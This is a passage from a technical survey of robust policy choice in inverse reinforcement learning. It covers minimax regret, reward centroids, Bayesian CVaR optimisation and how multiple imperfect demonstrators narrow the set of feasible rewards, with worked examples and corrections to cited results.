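*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) and other later papers cite Xu's work for the claim that finding the policy with the smallest worst regret is NP-hard. Xu makes this claim, but his theorem shows only that evaluating a given policy is hard. That doesn't by itself prove that the best policy is hard to find, although it does prevent any method that must evaluate its candidates exactly from being efficient in general.

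The theorem also allows arbitrary inequalities. A feasible set from a single demonstrator has more structure, and the theorem doesn't show whether that structure makes the worst reward easier to find.

### Exact methods and approximations

If the set of rewards has few corners, the problem is easy. The analyst computes the best return at each corner $r_i$ and solves one linear program, which chooses an occupancy measure $d$ and a number $z$ to

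$$\text{minimise } z\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^*(r_i)-\langle d,r_i\rangle\le z\ \text{ for every corner } r_i .$$

With two corners, as in the two-route example, this gives the mixture with one third on the top route.

Regan and Boutilier's 2009 method handles larger sets by adding corners only when it needs them. It solves the same program for a short list of rewards, then looks for the reward that is worst for the resulting policy and adds it to the list. It stops when the newly found regret is no larger than $z$. The search for the worst reward is a mixed-integer program, with a variable $I_{s,a}$ equal to 1 for one best action in each state and 0 for the others. For a large constant $M$, the constraints

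$$V(s)\ge Q(s,a),\qquad V(s)\le Q(s,a)+M(1-I_{s,a})$$

force $V(s)$ to equal the value of the best action.

Solving the mixed-integer program exactly was feasible only for small problems. Letting the variables take fractional values turns it into a linear program, and on random problems the error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%. But the relaxed search can miss the worst reward, so the regret it computes is only a lower bound, and a guarantee requires an upper bound. The sampling approach in Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues' *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* can also underestimate regret, because the worst reward in a finite sample may be less bad than the worst in the whole set.

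Other methods list policies instead of rewards. A policy is nondominated if it is optimal under at least one reward in the set, and the adversary never needs any other kind. With a complete list of these policies, finding the worst reward takes one small linear program per policy. The list can contain up to $A^S$ policies for $S$ states and $A$ actions, but its length depends mainly on how many numbers describe the reward. In their 2010 experiments with 64 states, Regan and Boutilier found these averages:

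| Numbers describing the reward | Nondominated policies | Time to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

An exact solution is therefore realistic for rewards built from a few features, but not for rewards with a separate value for every state and action.

A partial list can still give a guarantee. Suppose that under every reward, the best policy on the list comes within $\eta$ of the optimal return. Then the regret computed from the list is too low by at most $\eta$. Regan and Boutilier prove that the worst regret of the chosen policy is within $2\eta$ of the smallest possible. This bound can be tightened to $\eta$, because the list can only underestimate regret. The chosen policy has the lowest computed worst regret, so that value is no higher than the smallest possible true worst regret. The policy's true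 worst regret is at most $\eta$ above its computed value, and so at most $\eta$ above the smallest possible.

To use this bound, the analyst has to know $\eta$. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier present an algorithm that provides it. The algorithm repeatedly finds the reward for which the current list of policies falls furthest short, then adds a policy that is optimal for that reward. In their tests, 500 policies brought $\eta$ below 1% of its initial value.

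Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, found a faster way to list the nondominated policies. Each nondominated policy is optimal in its own region of the reward space, and their algorithm moves from each region to its neighbours. Its running time is proportional to the number of nondominated policies. Problems with 64 states, 5 actions and rewards described by four numbers had about 10,700 such policies on average. An approximate version came within 1% of the minimax regret in 33 seconds, using 842 of them. Regan and Boutilier's 2010 algorithm did not reach that accuracy within the 20-minute limit.

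### Why rewards need bounds

All of these methods assume a bounded set of rewards. The constraints from demonstrations don't bound the set, because multiplying the reward by a thousand doesn't change an optimal expert's behavior. In the building where someone has swapped the rooms behind the two doors, the feasible rewards include 1,000 points for opening door A and 1,000 points for being in room X. After the swap, door A is optimal under the first reward and door B under the second, so every policy loses at least 500 points in expectation under one of them. Because these rewards can be scaled up without limit, every policy has infinite worst-case regret.

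A suboptimality tolerance doesn't prevent this, because it never excludes multiples of a reward under which the expert is exactly optimal. The entropy-regularised model fixes the reward's scale but still allows shaping. For the expert who opens door A 98.2% of the time, a reward of 100 points for opening door A and $-99$ for reaching room X fits the behaviour exactly, because door A is still worth one point more than door B. After the rewiring, door A is worth 100 and door B is worth $-99$. Choosing by coin toss then loses 99.5 points on average compared with opening door A, and splitting the one-point difference into larger opposing rewards makes the loss as large as we like.

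An analyst can copy an optimal expert in the original environment without bounding the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli explain in *Generalizing Behavior* that for a new environment, the analyst has to restrict the rewards to a bounded region to keep the objective finite. They use the cube in which every reward lies between $-1$ and 1, but object that it is unclear what bias this introduces compared with another region.

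### How the bounds choose the policy

For the rewired building, it is possible to work out the bias. The entropy-regularised expert's behaviour implies that the door rewards favour door A by $t$ and the room rewards favour room X by $1-t$. Bounds on the two kinds of reward determine which values of $t$ are possible:

| Door rewards | Room rewards | Possible $t$ | Policy with smallest worst regret | Its worst regret |
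|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | each door half the time | 0.5 |
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | $-1$ to 2 | each door half the time | 1.5 |
| 0 to 0.75 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.75 | door A one third of the time | 0.33 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | always door B | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | always door A | 0 |

The recommended actions in the last two rows are opposites, though both come from the same demonstrations and both have a guarantee of zero regret. Capping the door rewards at 0.5 means that at least half the credit must go to the rooms, which settles the decision. An analyst who picked the cap for convenience would have no warning that it had determined the action, because the reported worst regret is lowest where the bounds influence the decision most.

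When the expert is exactly optimal, the region's shape matters more than its size, because stretching every bound by the same factor multiplies every regret by that factor and leaves the best policy unchanged. In the other two models, size can also affect the policy.

The worst-case return depends only on the lower bound of the reward, while regret also depends on the upper bound. In the example with the unknown square, limiting the square's value to between $-1$ and 0 reduces the probability of crossing from 0.65 to 0.30 under the regret rule, but the worst-case return still favours the detour. It would favour crossing if the analyst knew that the square's value was at least $-0.2$.

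Recomputing the policy under several defensible bounds is a sensible precaution. If the policy changes, the analyst can ask someone who knows the preferences to narrow the bounds that affect it. Regan and Boutilier's 2009 paper uses regret to choose the questions, which take the form "Is this reward at least $b$?" Each question is about a reward that has a wide range of possible values and is collected often by either the current robust policy or its adversary.

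On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, this procedure found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. By then, the intervals of possible rewards still had 68% of their original total length. A procedure that always halved the widest interval shrank the total to 16% but reduced regret more slowly. Choosing policies and questions by worst-case return was also less effective, even when measured by worst-case return, except at the very beginning. In a second test, on allocating computing resources between two servers, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions covering only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs.

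## Averaging over the feasible set and measuring risk

Minimising the worst regret is hard because the analyst has to search for the worst reward. Minimising the average regret avoids that search, but the analyst must decide how much weight to give each feasible reward.

### Average regret depends only on the mean reward

Let $w(r)$ be a probability density over the feasible set $\mathcal F$, and let $\bar r=\int_{\mathcal F}w(r)\,r\,dr$ be the mean reward under it. Because return is linear in the reward, the average regret of a policy $\pi$ is

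$$\int_{\mathcal F}w(r)\big(J^*(r)-J^\pi(r)\big)\,dr=\int_{\mathcal F}w(r)\,J^*(r)\,dr-\langle d^\pi,\bar r\rangle .$$

The first term on the right contains all the difficult maximisations, but it is the same for every policy. The policy with the smallest average regret is therefore the one with the highest return under $\bar r$, which ordinary planning can find. Lazzati and Metelli trace this argument to Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 paper. The argument also holds under new dynamics or a cost limit, as long as $J^*$ and $J^\pi$ refer to the environment and policies being considered. The analyst needs the first term only to calculate the average regret itself, which requires solving one planning problem per sampled reward.

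In the earlier example, where the expert's route earns 100 or 70 and the other route always earns 90, averaging selects the expert's route if the probability that it earns 100 is above two-thirds.

The spread of the rewards around their mean does not affect the choice. In the earlier example, the agent can cross an unknown square or take a detour with a reward of $-0.3$. If every value of the square from $-1$ to 1 is equally likely, its mean is 0 and the agent always crosses under the averaging rule. It would also always cross if the range were $-100$ to 100. For the original range, the policy with the smallest worst regret hedged by crossing 65% of the time, but a planner with a single mean reward gains nothing by randomising.

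### A uniform prior is not neutral between policies

An analyst with no data about likely rewards might give equal weight to every reward in a cube, such as the one with all values between $-1$ and 1. This prior is not neutral, as shown earlier by the example of a very patient agent that can stay where it is or move to a second state with two repeatable rewards. Lazzati and Metelli measure the bias by the probability that each policy is optimal.

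This agent has four deterministic policies. The policy that stays and prefers the first of the two actions in the second state is optimal only if staying has the largest of the three repeatable rewards and that first action has the second largest. This is one of six equally likely orderings, so the two policies that stay have a probability of one-sixth each and the two that move have one-third each. A neutral prior would give each policy a quarter.

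The bias can be more extreme when rewards depend only on the state. Suppose an agent in either of two states can stay or switch to the other. Always switching is optimal only if the two states have the same reward. The uniform prior assigns probability zero to equal rewards, and therefore to an expert who always alternates between the states, even if an analyst observes one doing so.

Noisy experts cause the same problem. With one state, two actions and an entropy weight of 1, the rewards in the cube that fit a given policy form a line segment. The segment is about 1.5 times as long for an expert who chooses the two actions equally often as for one who chooses them one-third and two-thirds of the time.

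### Bounding values instead of rewards

Lazzati and Metelli propose a uniform prior over a different set. Instead of bounding the rewards, they bound the values and gaps that the rewards imply. For a policy $\pi$ that is optimal in all states of a discounted task, the formula for the feasible rewards becomes

$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]-G(s,a),$$

where $V$ and the gap $G$ have the same meaning as before. For an optimal expert, the new set requires

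$$|V(s)|\le C_1k_\pi,\qquad 0\le G(s,a)\le C_2,\qquad k_\pi=\big|\det(I-\gamma P_\pi)\big|^{-1/S},$$

where $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$, and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions.

The factor $k_\pi$ corrects a distortion. The formula for $r$ maps a box of values and gaps to a region of rewards, and it multiplies the volume by $|\det(I-\gamma P_\pi)|$. The region in which $\pi$ is optimal therefore has volume

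$$\big|\det(I-\gamma P_\pi)\big|\,(2C_1k_\pi)^S\,C_2^{\,S(A-1)}=(2C_1)^S\,C_2^{\,S(A-1)},$$

which is the same for every deterministic policy. In the example with the patient agent and $\gamma=0.9$, the determinant is 0.01 for a policy that stays and 0.1 for one that moves. The bound on the values is accordingly $10\,C_1$ for the first and about $3.2\,C_1$ for the second.

The two noisy behaviour models don't need this correction. The expert's action frequencies determine the gaps, and the mapping from values to rewards scales volume by the same factor for all policies, so constant bounds are enough.

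The new set can be far larger than the cube, although Lazzati and Metelli describe the two as close in size. With $\gamma=0.9$, constants of 20 are enough for the set to contain the cube, but in the same example the set also contains rewards as high as 380.

### The centroids in closed form

The mean of this prior over the feasible set is the reward centroid. The bounds on $V$ are symmetric around zero, so the value terms average to zero. For an optimal expert, each gap is uniform between 0 and $C_2$, so the average reward of the other actions is $C_2/2$ lower than that of the expert's action. Adding a constant and rescaling gives the expert's action a reward of 1 and the others 0.

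In a state the expert never visits, any of the $A$ actions could be the best. Each action has a zero gap in $1/A$ of the cases, so its rescaled average is $1/A$.

The table gives the centroids for three behaviour models, with examples from the three-action task. The third is Ramachandran and Amir's model, in which the expert plays each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$. The formulas for the noisy models assume that the expert visits every state.

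| Behaviour model | Reward centroid, after rescaling | Observed play | Centroid in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for the expert's action, 0 for others, $1/A$ in unvisited states | always action 1 | $(1,0,0)$ |
| Entropy-regularised | $\log\pi^E(a\mid s)$ | 80%, 10%, 10% | $(-0.22,-2.30,-2.30)$ |
| Ramachandran and Amir | $\log\dfrac{\pi^E(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi^E(a'\mid s)}$ | 80%, 10%, 10% | $(0,-2.08,-2.08)$ |

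The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ and the dynamics have dropped out. The analyst therefore doesn't have to choose the constants, though for the noisy models $C_2$ must be large enough to admit the expert's policy. Up to a constant, the second formula is the log-policy reward that some likelihood and adversarial methods also produce.

### Estimating the centroids

Because the centroids depend only on the expert's policy and the states it visits, the analyst can estimate them from stored demonstrations. For a deterministic optimal expert, the estimator lists the visited states and the action taken in each. With $N$ trajectories of at least $S$ steps, it recovers the centroid exactly with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

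$$N\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p_{\min}}\log\frac{S_E}{\delta}.$$

Here $S_E$ is the number of states the expert can reach, and $p_{\min}$ is the probability that a trajectory passes through the least-visited one. With 100 such states, each appearing in at least 5% of trajectories, about 150 trajectories give 95% confidence. Longer trajectories raise $p_{\min}$ but take more effort to record.

For the noisy models, the estimator counts the expert's actions, raises any frequency below a threshold $\pi_{\min}$ to that threshold, and takes logarithms. The threshold prevents logarithms of zero, and the theorem assumes that every true action probability is at least as large. Lazzati and Metelli state that for the entropy-regularised model an error of at most $\epsilon$ in every reward requires

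$$N\ \ge\ \frac{16}{p_{\min}\,\epsilon^2\,\pi_{\min}}\log^2\frac{4SA}{\delta}.$$

Their proof actually gives $\pi_{\min}^2$ in the denominator, because taking the logarithm can multiply an error in a probability by $1/\pi_{\min}$, and the number of samples grows with the square of the required precision. An inequality that uses the small variance of rare actions, such as Bernstein's, should recover the stated rate. For 100 states, five actions, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $p_{\min}=\pi_{\min}=0.05$, the stated formula gives about 72 million trajectories, and the one from the proof gives about 1.4 billion.

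An error of $\epsilon$ in the centroid changes the best achievable return by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, in any new environment and under any cost limit. This bound compares returns under the estimated and exact centroids, so it does not cover the distance between the centroid and the target.

### What the grid simulations tested

Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations on a 10 by 10 grid where the agent can move in four directions or stay put. In the new environment, each movement action takes the agent in the opposite direction, and in some runs part of the grid is also blocked. The simulations used the expert's exact policy on the states the expert visits, so they had no estimation error.

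They compared planning with the centroid against a "mimic" policy, whose occupancy measure in the new environment is as close as possible to the expert's in the old one. The two behaved similarly. For example, when the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped, both tended to return to the same states and take the same actions there. The mimic policy gave more weight to states where the expert had spent more time, while the centroid's policy weighted all visited states equally. With an obstacle in the way and a discount factor of 0.9, the mimic policy went around it to reach the states beyond. The centroid's policy went to nearer states instead, and went around the obstacle only when the discount factor was 0.99.

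In unvisited states, the noisy-model estimators give every action a reward equal to the logarithm of the threshold. The simulations set the threshold at one in a million, so this reward is about $-14$, the lowest possible. The agent therefore returns quickly to visited states. This caution comes from the threshold rather than from averaging over feasible rewards, since the formulas for the noisy models assume that every state has been visited.

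One baseline copied the expert's actions and acted at random elsewhere, which often led to pointless behaviour under the reversed controls. The other planned with a random feasible reward, and its behaviour bore little relation to the expert's.

The second baseline illustrates Lazzati and Metelli's argument for averaging. They consider it too optimistic to plan with an arbitrary feasible reward, because this works well only if that reward resembles the target. Averaging lies between this approach and worst-case methods, which they consider too cautious, and it reduces to ordinary planning. The simulations support their criticism of arbitrary selection, but they included no worst-case method. They also had no target reward, so they could not measure any method's regret.

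### The centroid mostly replays the expert

The centroid works well in the original environment. For the noisy models, it differs from the target only by shaping and scale, so planning with it gives a policy that is optimal under the target. With the expert who plays three actions 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, the planner always plays the first, which is better than copying the expert.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that if an expert of Ramachandran and Amir's kind visits every state, planning with the centroid reproduces the expert's favourite actions in any new environment. The centroid assigns a reward of 0 to the favourite action in each state and negative rewards to all others, so an agent that always takes the favourites earns the maximum. The same is true for a deterministic optimal expert who visits every state. In both cases, the new environment's dynamics have no effect on the policy,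 although adapting to them was the reason for learning a reward.

The entropy-regularised centroid responds to the dynamics, but partly for the wrong reason. If the expert plays one action 98% of the time, that action gets a reward of $-0.02$, whereas if the expert divides play equally among five actions, each gets $-1.61$. The agent therefore favours states where the expert was decisive, whether or not those states are good. Fu and colleagues showed in 2017 that log-policy rewards can fail in new environments, so they added assumptions that narrow the feasible set.

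In the building with two doors, the entropy-regularised expert opens door A 98.2% of the time, so the centroid, restored to its original scale, gives door A one point more than door B and gives both rooms zero. After someone swaps the rooms, the planner still opens door A. If the target was a point for being in room X, the planner loses the full point, while choosing the door by coin toss loses at most half a point on average.

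This choice depends on a questionable prior. As before, let door A be worth $t$ more than door B, and room X be worth $1-t$ more than room Y. Symmetric bounds on the values make $t$ symmetric around 1, so $t=0$ and $t=2$ have equal weight. With $t=0$, the expert only wants to be in room X. With $t=2$, the expert values room Y one point more than room X, but values opening door A two points more than opening door B. Few people would find these explanations equally plausible. A uniform prior on rewards between 0 and 1 would instead make $t$ average 0.5, leaving the planner indifferent.

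Neutrality between policies can also fail in the new environment. In another of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, both of the agent's actions originally keep it in the first state, but in the new environment the second action leads to another state. With the constants $C_1=1$ and $C_2=2$ and a very patient agent, their volumes imply that staying is optimal with probability one-third and leaving with probability two-thirds. This is the same imbalance they criticised in the cube. No prior on rewards can be neutral between policies in every environment, so the analyst has to choose where neutrality matters.

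### Posteriors over rewards

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning uses the demonstrations to update a prior. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use the likelihood from Ramachandran and Amir's model, so that the posterior is

$$P(r\mid D)\ \propto\ P(r)\,\prod_{i=1}^{m}\pi_r(a_i\mid s_i).$$

Here $D$ consists of $m$ demonstrated pairs $(s_i,a_i)$, and $\pi_r$ is the policy the model predicts for an expert with reward $r$. This policy depends on the optimal action values $Q^*_r$. A reward gains probability when the expert's actions have high values under it compared with the alternatives. A larger $\beta$ means more confidence in the expert.

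This distribution rarely has a usable formula, so Brown and colleagues draw samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The algorithm proposes a small random change to the current reward weights, computes the likelihood of the demonstrations under the new weights, and accepts or rejects the change with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two posteriors. Each proposal requires solving a planning problem to get $Q^*_r$. They discard the first 500 samples and thin the rest to make them less correlated, so getting 2,000 usable samples requires solving at least 2,500 planning problems. They fix the length of the weight vector at 1, because the scale of the reward does not affect optimal behaviour.

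Planning with the mean of the sampled rewards minimises average regret under the posterior. But where the reward is only partially identifiable, the prior still matters even with unlimited data.

### Conditional value at risk

A policy with a good average can still do very badly under some plausible rewards. Brown and colleagues take a middle course between the average and the worst case by also looking at the average over the worst part of the posterior. For a risk level $\alpha$, such as 0.95, the conditional value at risk of a policy is its average return over the worst $1-\alpha$ of the probability. It has the equivalent form

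$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X]=\max_{\sigma}\Big\{\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\sigma-X)\big]\Big\},$$

where $X$ is the policy's return under a random reward from the posterior. The best cut-off $\sigma$ is the return that separates the worst $1-\alpha$ of cases from the rest. The cut-off itself, called value at risk, is a simpler measure, but it is insensitive to how bad those cases are, and finding the policy that maximises it is NP-hard.

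With a weight $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 on the average, Brown and colleagues maximise

$$\kappa\,\mathbb E[X]+(1-\kappa)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X].$$

Setting $\kappa=1$ gives the mean-reward policy, and $\kappa=0$ considers only the worst part of the posterior.

Suppose that in the rewired building the posterior puts 80% on a point for being in room X and 20% on a point for opening door A. The mean-reward policy always opens door B, which now leads to room X. It returns 0.8 on average, but nothing if the true reward is for opening door A. With $\alpha=0.9$ and $\kappa=0$, the rule chooses the coin toss, as the worst-case rule does, because the worst 10% of the probability lies entirely on whichever reward is less favourable. Raising $\kappa$ has no effect until 0.625, where the choice jumps to door B. Lowering $\alpha$ below 0.6 with $\kappa=0$ has the same effect. The two settings represent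 similar preferences, and in small problems the policy can stay the same over wide ranges of both.

With samples $r_1,\dots,r_N$ from the posterior, a linear program finds the policy. It chooses an occupancy measure $d$, the cut-off $\sigma$ and shortfalls $z_1,\dots,z_N$ to

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad&\frac{\kappa}{N}\sum_i\langle d,r_i\rangle+(1-\kappa)\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N}\sum_i z_i\Big)\\ \text{subject to}\quad&z_i\ge\sigma-\langle d,r_i\rangle,\quad z_i\ge 0\quad\text{for every } i .\end{aligned}$$

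The objective penalises shortfalls, so at the optimum each $z_i$ equals the amount by which the return under $r_i$ falls below the cut-off, or zero if there is no shortfall. The usual linear constraints keep $d$ consistent with the dynamics. (In an appendix of the paper, the shortfall term has the wrong sign, which would make the program unbounded.) Solving the program for a grid with 3,600 states took an average of 119 seconds on a laptop, excluding posterior sampling.

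Brown and colleagues also use a version, which they call baseline regret, that measures returns relative to the expert's by replacing $\langle d,r_i\rangle$ with $\langle d-d^{\pi^E},r_i\rangle$. One could use true regret in the same way, since $J^*(r_i)$ is a constant for each sample and the sampler has already computed it by solving the planning problem. Sampling avoids the hard search for the worst reward but, like the earlier sampling method for regret, does not provide a worst-case guarantee.

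### A factory and an ambiguous demonstration

The first experiment in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* uses a prior and no demonstrations. A machine ages through four states, and in each one the agent can replace its parts or do nothing. Replacing them has a roughly known cost. Doing nothing has a low average cost but a small chance of a very high one, and the risk grows as the machine ages. With 2,000 sampled rewards and $\alpha=0.99$, the mean-reward policy never replaces anything. With $\kappa=0$, the policy always replaces parts in the oldest state and sometimes does so in the two middle states. With intermediate values of $\kappa$, average return is slightly lower, but returns in the worst 1% of cases (20 samples) are much better.

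The second experiment uses a grid of white and red cells with unknown costs. A single demonstration passes only through white cells and gives no guidance for the top right corner, where the shortest way out crosses red. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 posterior samples and set $\alpha=0.95$. The mean-reward policy took the shortcut. With $\kappa=0$, the version based on returns also crossed one red cell, because white cells might be costly too and a long detour crosses many of them. The baseline-regret version avoided red completely, because it compares the agent's return with the demonstrator's, and costly white cells would lower both returns while costly red cells would lower only the agent's.

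Both versions beat maximum entropy and a 2008 worst-case method by Syed, Bowling and Schapire. Those methods match the expert's feature totals, which in this grid led to highly random policies that sometimes wandered away from the exit. However, Brown and colleagues scored every method on the posterior that their own method optimises, so no policy can have both a higher average and a better tail than theirs on the samples used in that optimisation. The experiment shows how large the differences can be, but testing whether the posterior is a good guide would require known target rewards.

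### Later risk measures and transport

The linear program needs a list of states, so it doesn't extend to continuous control. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) improves the policy by gradient steps instead. It also covers the entropic risk measure, $-\tfrac1\eta\log\mathbb E[e^{-\eta X}]$, which approaches the average return as $\eta$ shrinks to zero and the worst return as $\eta$ grows. Unlike conditional value at risk, this measure has a gradient everywhere. The paper argues that an agent minimising baseline regret doesn't have to simply imitate the demonstrator. If the posterior leaves little doubt that some states are good or bad, the agent can visit the good ones more often than the demonstrator did, and imitate only where it's uncertain which states are good.

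Optimal transport offers another way to combine information about rewards. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) surveys its uses, including comparisons of a learner's occupancy measure with an expert's. The mimic policy in the grid simulations minimises a sum of absolute differences, which penalises a visit one cell from the expert's path as much as a visit ten cells away, whereas a transport distance would penalise the farther visit more.

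Transport also gives a kind of centroid for distributions, the Wasserstein barycentre. Suppose one posterior puts all its probability on a reward of one point for opening door A, and another puts all its probability on a reward of one point for being in room X. Mixing them equally gives each reward a probability of one half. The barycentre (with squared Euclidean distances) puts all its probability on the reward halfway between, which gives half a point for each. The mean reward is the same, so a planner that minimises average regret makes the same choice with either distribution. But only the mixture retains the disagreement as risk, so an analyst who cares about bad outcomes should compute conditional value at risk from the mixture.

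### When a prior is good enough

A prior has some authority if it comes from evidence, such as rewards learned in earlier tasks or a survey of the people the system will serve. It doesn't have to be exact. Let $\bar r$ be the mean reward under the prior, and suppose the true mean over the cases the policy will meet differs from it by at most $\epsilon$ in each state and action. Over $H$ steps, this changes the average return of any policy by at most $H\epsilon$. If the mean-reward policy beats the robust policy by $g$ under the prior, it therefore still has the higher average return as long as

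$$g>2H\epsilon .$$

In the rewired building, a prior of 80% on the room gives the mean-reward policy an average return of 0.8, against 0.5 for the coin toss. Always opening door B remains better on average as long as the room is the target in more than half the cases, so this prior could be wrong by up to 30 percentage points, while a prior of 55% could be wrong by only 5. The inequality is more conservative than this direct calculation, but it applies when the analyst can't work out the exact break-even point.

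The comparison is most meaningful when there are many cases, such as when a company deploys the same policy for thousands of customers with different rewards. With a single target and a single deployment, the average describes the analyst's beliefs rather than a frequency, and later gains will not offset a severe loss. Conditional value at risk accounts for how severe the losses are, but it relies on the prior in the tail of the distribution, where there is usually the least evidence.

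The neutral prior behind the reward centroids doesn't meet this standard. Lazzati and Metelli say that they use it only as a mathematical tool and do not assume the target comes from it. The average regret minimised under this prior therefore doesn't estimate the loss in any actual population.

An analyst with several defensible priors can combine the two approaches. Each prior gives one mean reward, and the small linear program for a set with few corners finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over those means. If the analyst's priors put between 40% and 80% probability on the room in the rewired building, the best policy for the mean reward opens door A at one end of that range and door B at the other. The linear program's policy opens door B three-quarters of the time, and its average return is at most 0.15 below the best for any prior in that range.

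## Shrinking the set with more demonstrators and environments

An analyst who cannot accept the worst-case loss of the robust choice can collect more evidence. A new constraint lowers the uninformativeness only if it removes the rewards that produce the worst case. When the analyst is estimating a return difference, the constraint must remove every feasible reward that puts the difference at one end of its range.

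In the three-action task, suppose an optimal expert always plays the first action. A second demonstrator always plays the second action and has a suboptimality tolerance of 0.1. The first action is the best, so the newcomer adds the constraint $r_1-r_2\le 0.1$. The feasible set shrinks from 33% of the cube to 5%, but the benefit depends on the application:

| Application | Uninformativeness before | After |
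|---|---|---|
| Estimating $r_1-r_2$ | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Estimating $r_2-r_3$ | 1 | 0.55 |
| Estimating $r_1-r_3$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Choosing after a rule forbids the first action | 0.5 | 0.09 |

In the last row, the robust policy previously chose the second and third actions with equal probability. It now chooses the second 91% of the time, because the third can be better by at most 0.1. The third row doesn't change, because the first action can still be better than the third by anything from 0 to 1.

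### A worse demonstrator beside an optimal one

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this combination of an optimal expert and weaker ones, with racing drivers of different skill as their example. An earlier version of the paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, works out which rewards a weaker demonstrator excludes. In the formula for the rewards that fit an optimal expert, $G(s,a)$ is the gap for an action the expert avoids, and a weaker demonstrator loses that much whenever it takes such an action. If its policy is $\pi_i$ and its value is within $t_i$ of the best in every state, then for every starting state $s_0$

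$$\sum_{s} N_i(s\mid s_0)\sum_a \pi_i(a\mid s)\,G(s,a)\ \le\ t_i ,$$

where $N_i(s\mid s_0)$ is the discounted number of visits to $s$.

The inequality involves only actions that the weaker demonstrator takes and the optimal expert avoids. It rules out no rewards if the two behave identically, or if $t_i$ is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest loss that rewards between 0 and 1 allow. The most useful demonstrator behaves differently from the expert but still does well. With $\gamma=0.9$, a gap can be as large as 10. If a demonstrator with a tolerance of 0.5 always takes some avoided action in a state, the gap there is at most 0.5. If that action also keeps the demonstrator in the same state forever, the discounted number of visits is 10, so the gap is at most 0.05.

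This information requires additional data. Let $\pi_{\min}$ be the lowest probability with which a weaker demonstrator plays any of its actions, and let $q$ be the largest tolerance divided by $\pi_{\min}$. If $q<1$, learning the feasible set to accuracy $\epsilon$ takes at least on the order of

$$\max\left\{\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\Big(S+\log\frac1\delta\Big),\ \ \frac{q^2S}{\pi_{\min}\,\epsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta\right\}$$

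samples on the hardest problems. The first term is the cost with the optimal expert alone. Uniform sampling matches the bound, up to constants and logarithms, when no tolerance exceeds $\pi_{\min}$. That is a mild condition for deterministic demonstrators, whose $\pi_{\min}$ is 1. For someone who plays an action 5% of the time, it requires a tolerance of at most 0.05, on a scale where returns can reach 10.

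### Several imperfect demonstrators and no optimal one

Often no demonstrator is optimal, so Kim and colleagues give each one a declared tolerance for suboptimality and intersect the resulting feasible sets. To fix the scale, they require the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one over all state-action pairs. They also normalise each occupancy measure to sum to one.

They characterise exactly when a newcomer with occupancy measure $d'$ and tolerance $t'$ shrinks the current set $\mathcal F$. It does so if and only if

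$$t'\ <\ \max_{r\in\mathcal F}\big\{J^*(r)-\langle d',r\rangle\big\}.$$

In other words, the current set must contain a reward under which the newcomer does worse than declared. Checking this means maximising regret over the set, which is the hard problem from the search for a robust policy, so Kim and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition. Let $Z$ be the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and $\alpha$ the share of its time that the newcomer spends outside $Z$. The set shrinks if

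$$t'<\frac{\alpha}{|Z|}.$$

The proof uses a reward that equals $1/|Z|$ on every pair in $Z$ and zero elsewhere. All earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, so it is in the current set. The new demonstrator is suboptimal under it by $\alpha/|Z|$, which exceeds the tolerance, so the new constraint removes this reward from the set.

If earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the newcomer spends 20% of its time elsewhere, the tolerance must be below 0.002. It must be this small because the rewards must sum to one. If rewards only had to lie between 0 and 1, the reward in the proof could assign 1 to each visited pair, and a tolerance below 0.2 would be enough. In either case, the condition guarantees only that the set shrinks. The reward that the proof removes may not affect the worst case in the analyst's application.

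### How close the intersection comes to the right rewards

Let $d^\star$ be the occupancy measure of the ideal policy, which is optimal under the target but which nobody demonstrates. Kim and colleagues measure the quality of the intersection by the worst regret of that policy over all the rewards still in the set:

$$\mathrm{Gap}=\max_{r\in\mathcal F}\big\{J^*(r)-\langle d^\star,r\rangle\big\}.$$

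The robust policy minimises worst regret, so its worst regret is at most this gap. The gap is therefore an upper bound on the uninformativeness for planning in the same environment. The two bounds on the gap assume that the declared tolerances are correct.

The first depends on how close the demonstrators come to the ideal policy. Take any mixture of demonstrators, with occupancy measure $d$ and average tolerance $t$. Then

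$$\mathrm{Gap}\ \le\ \lVert d-d^\star\rVert_1+t .$$

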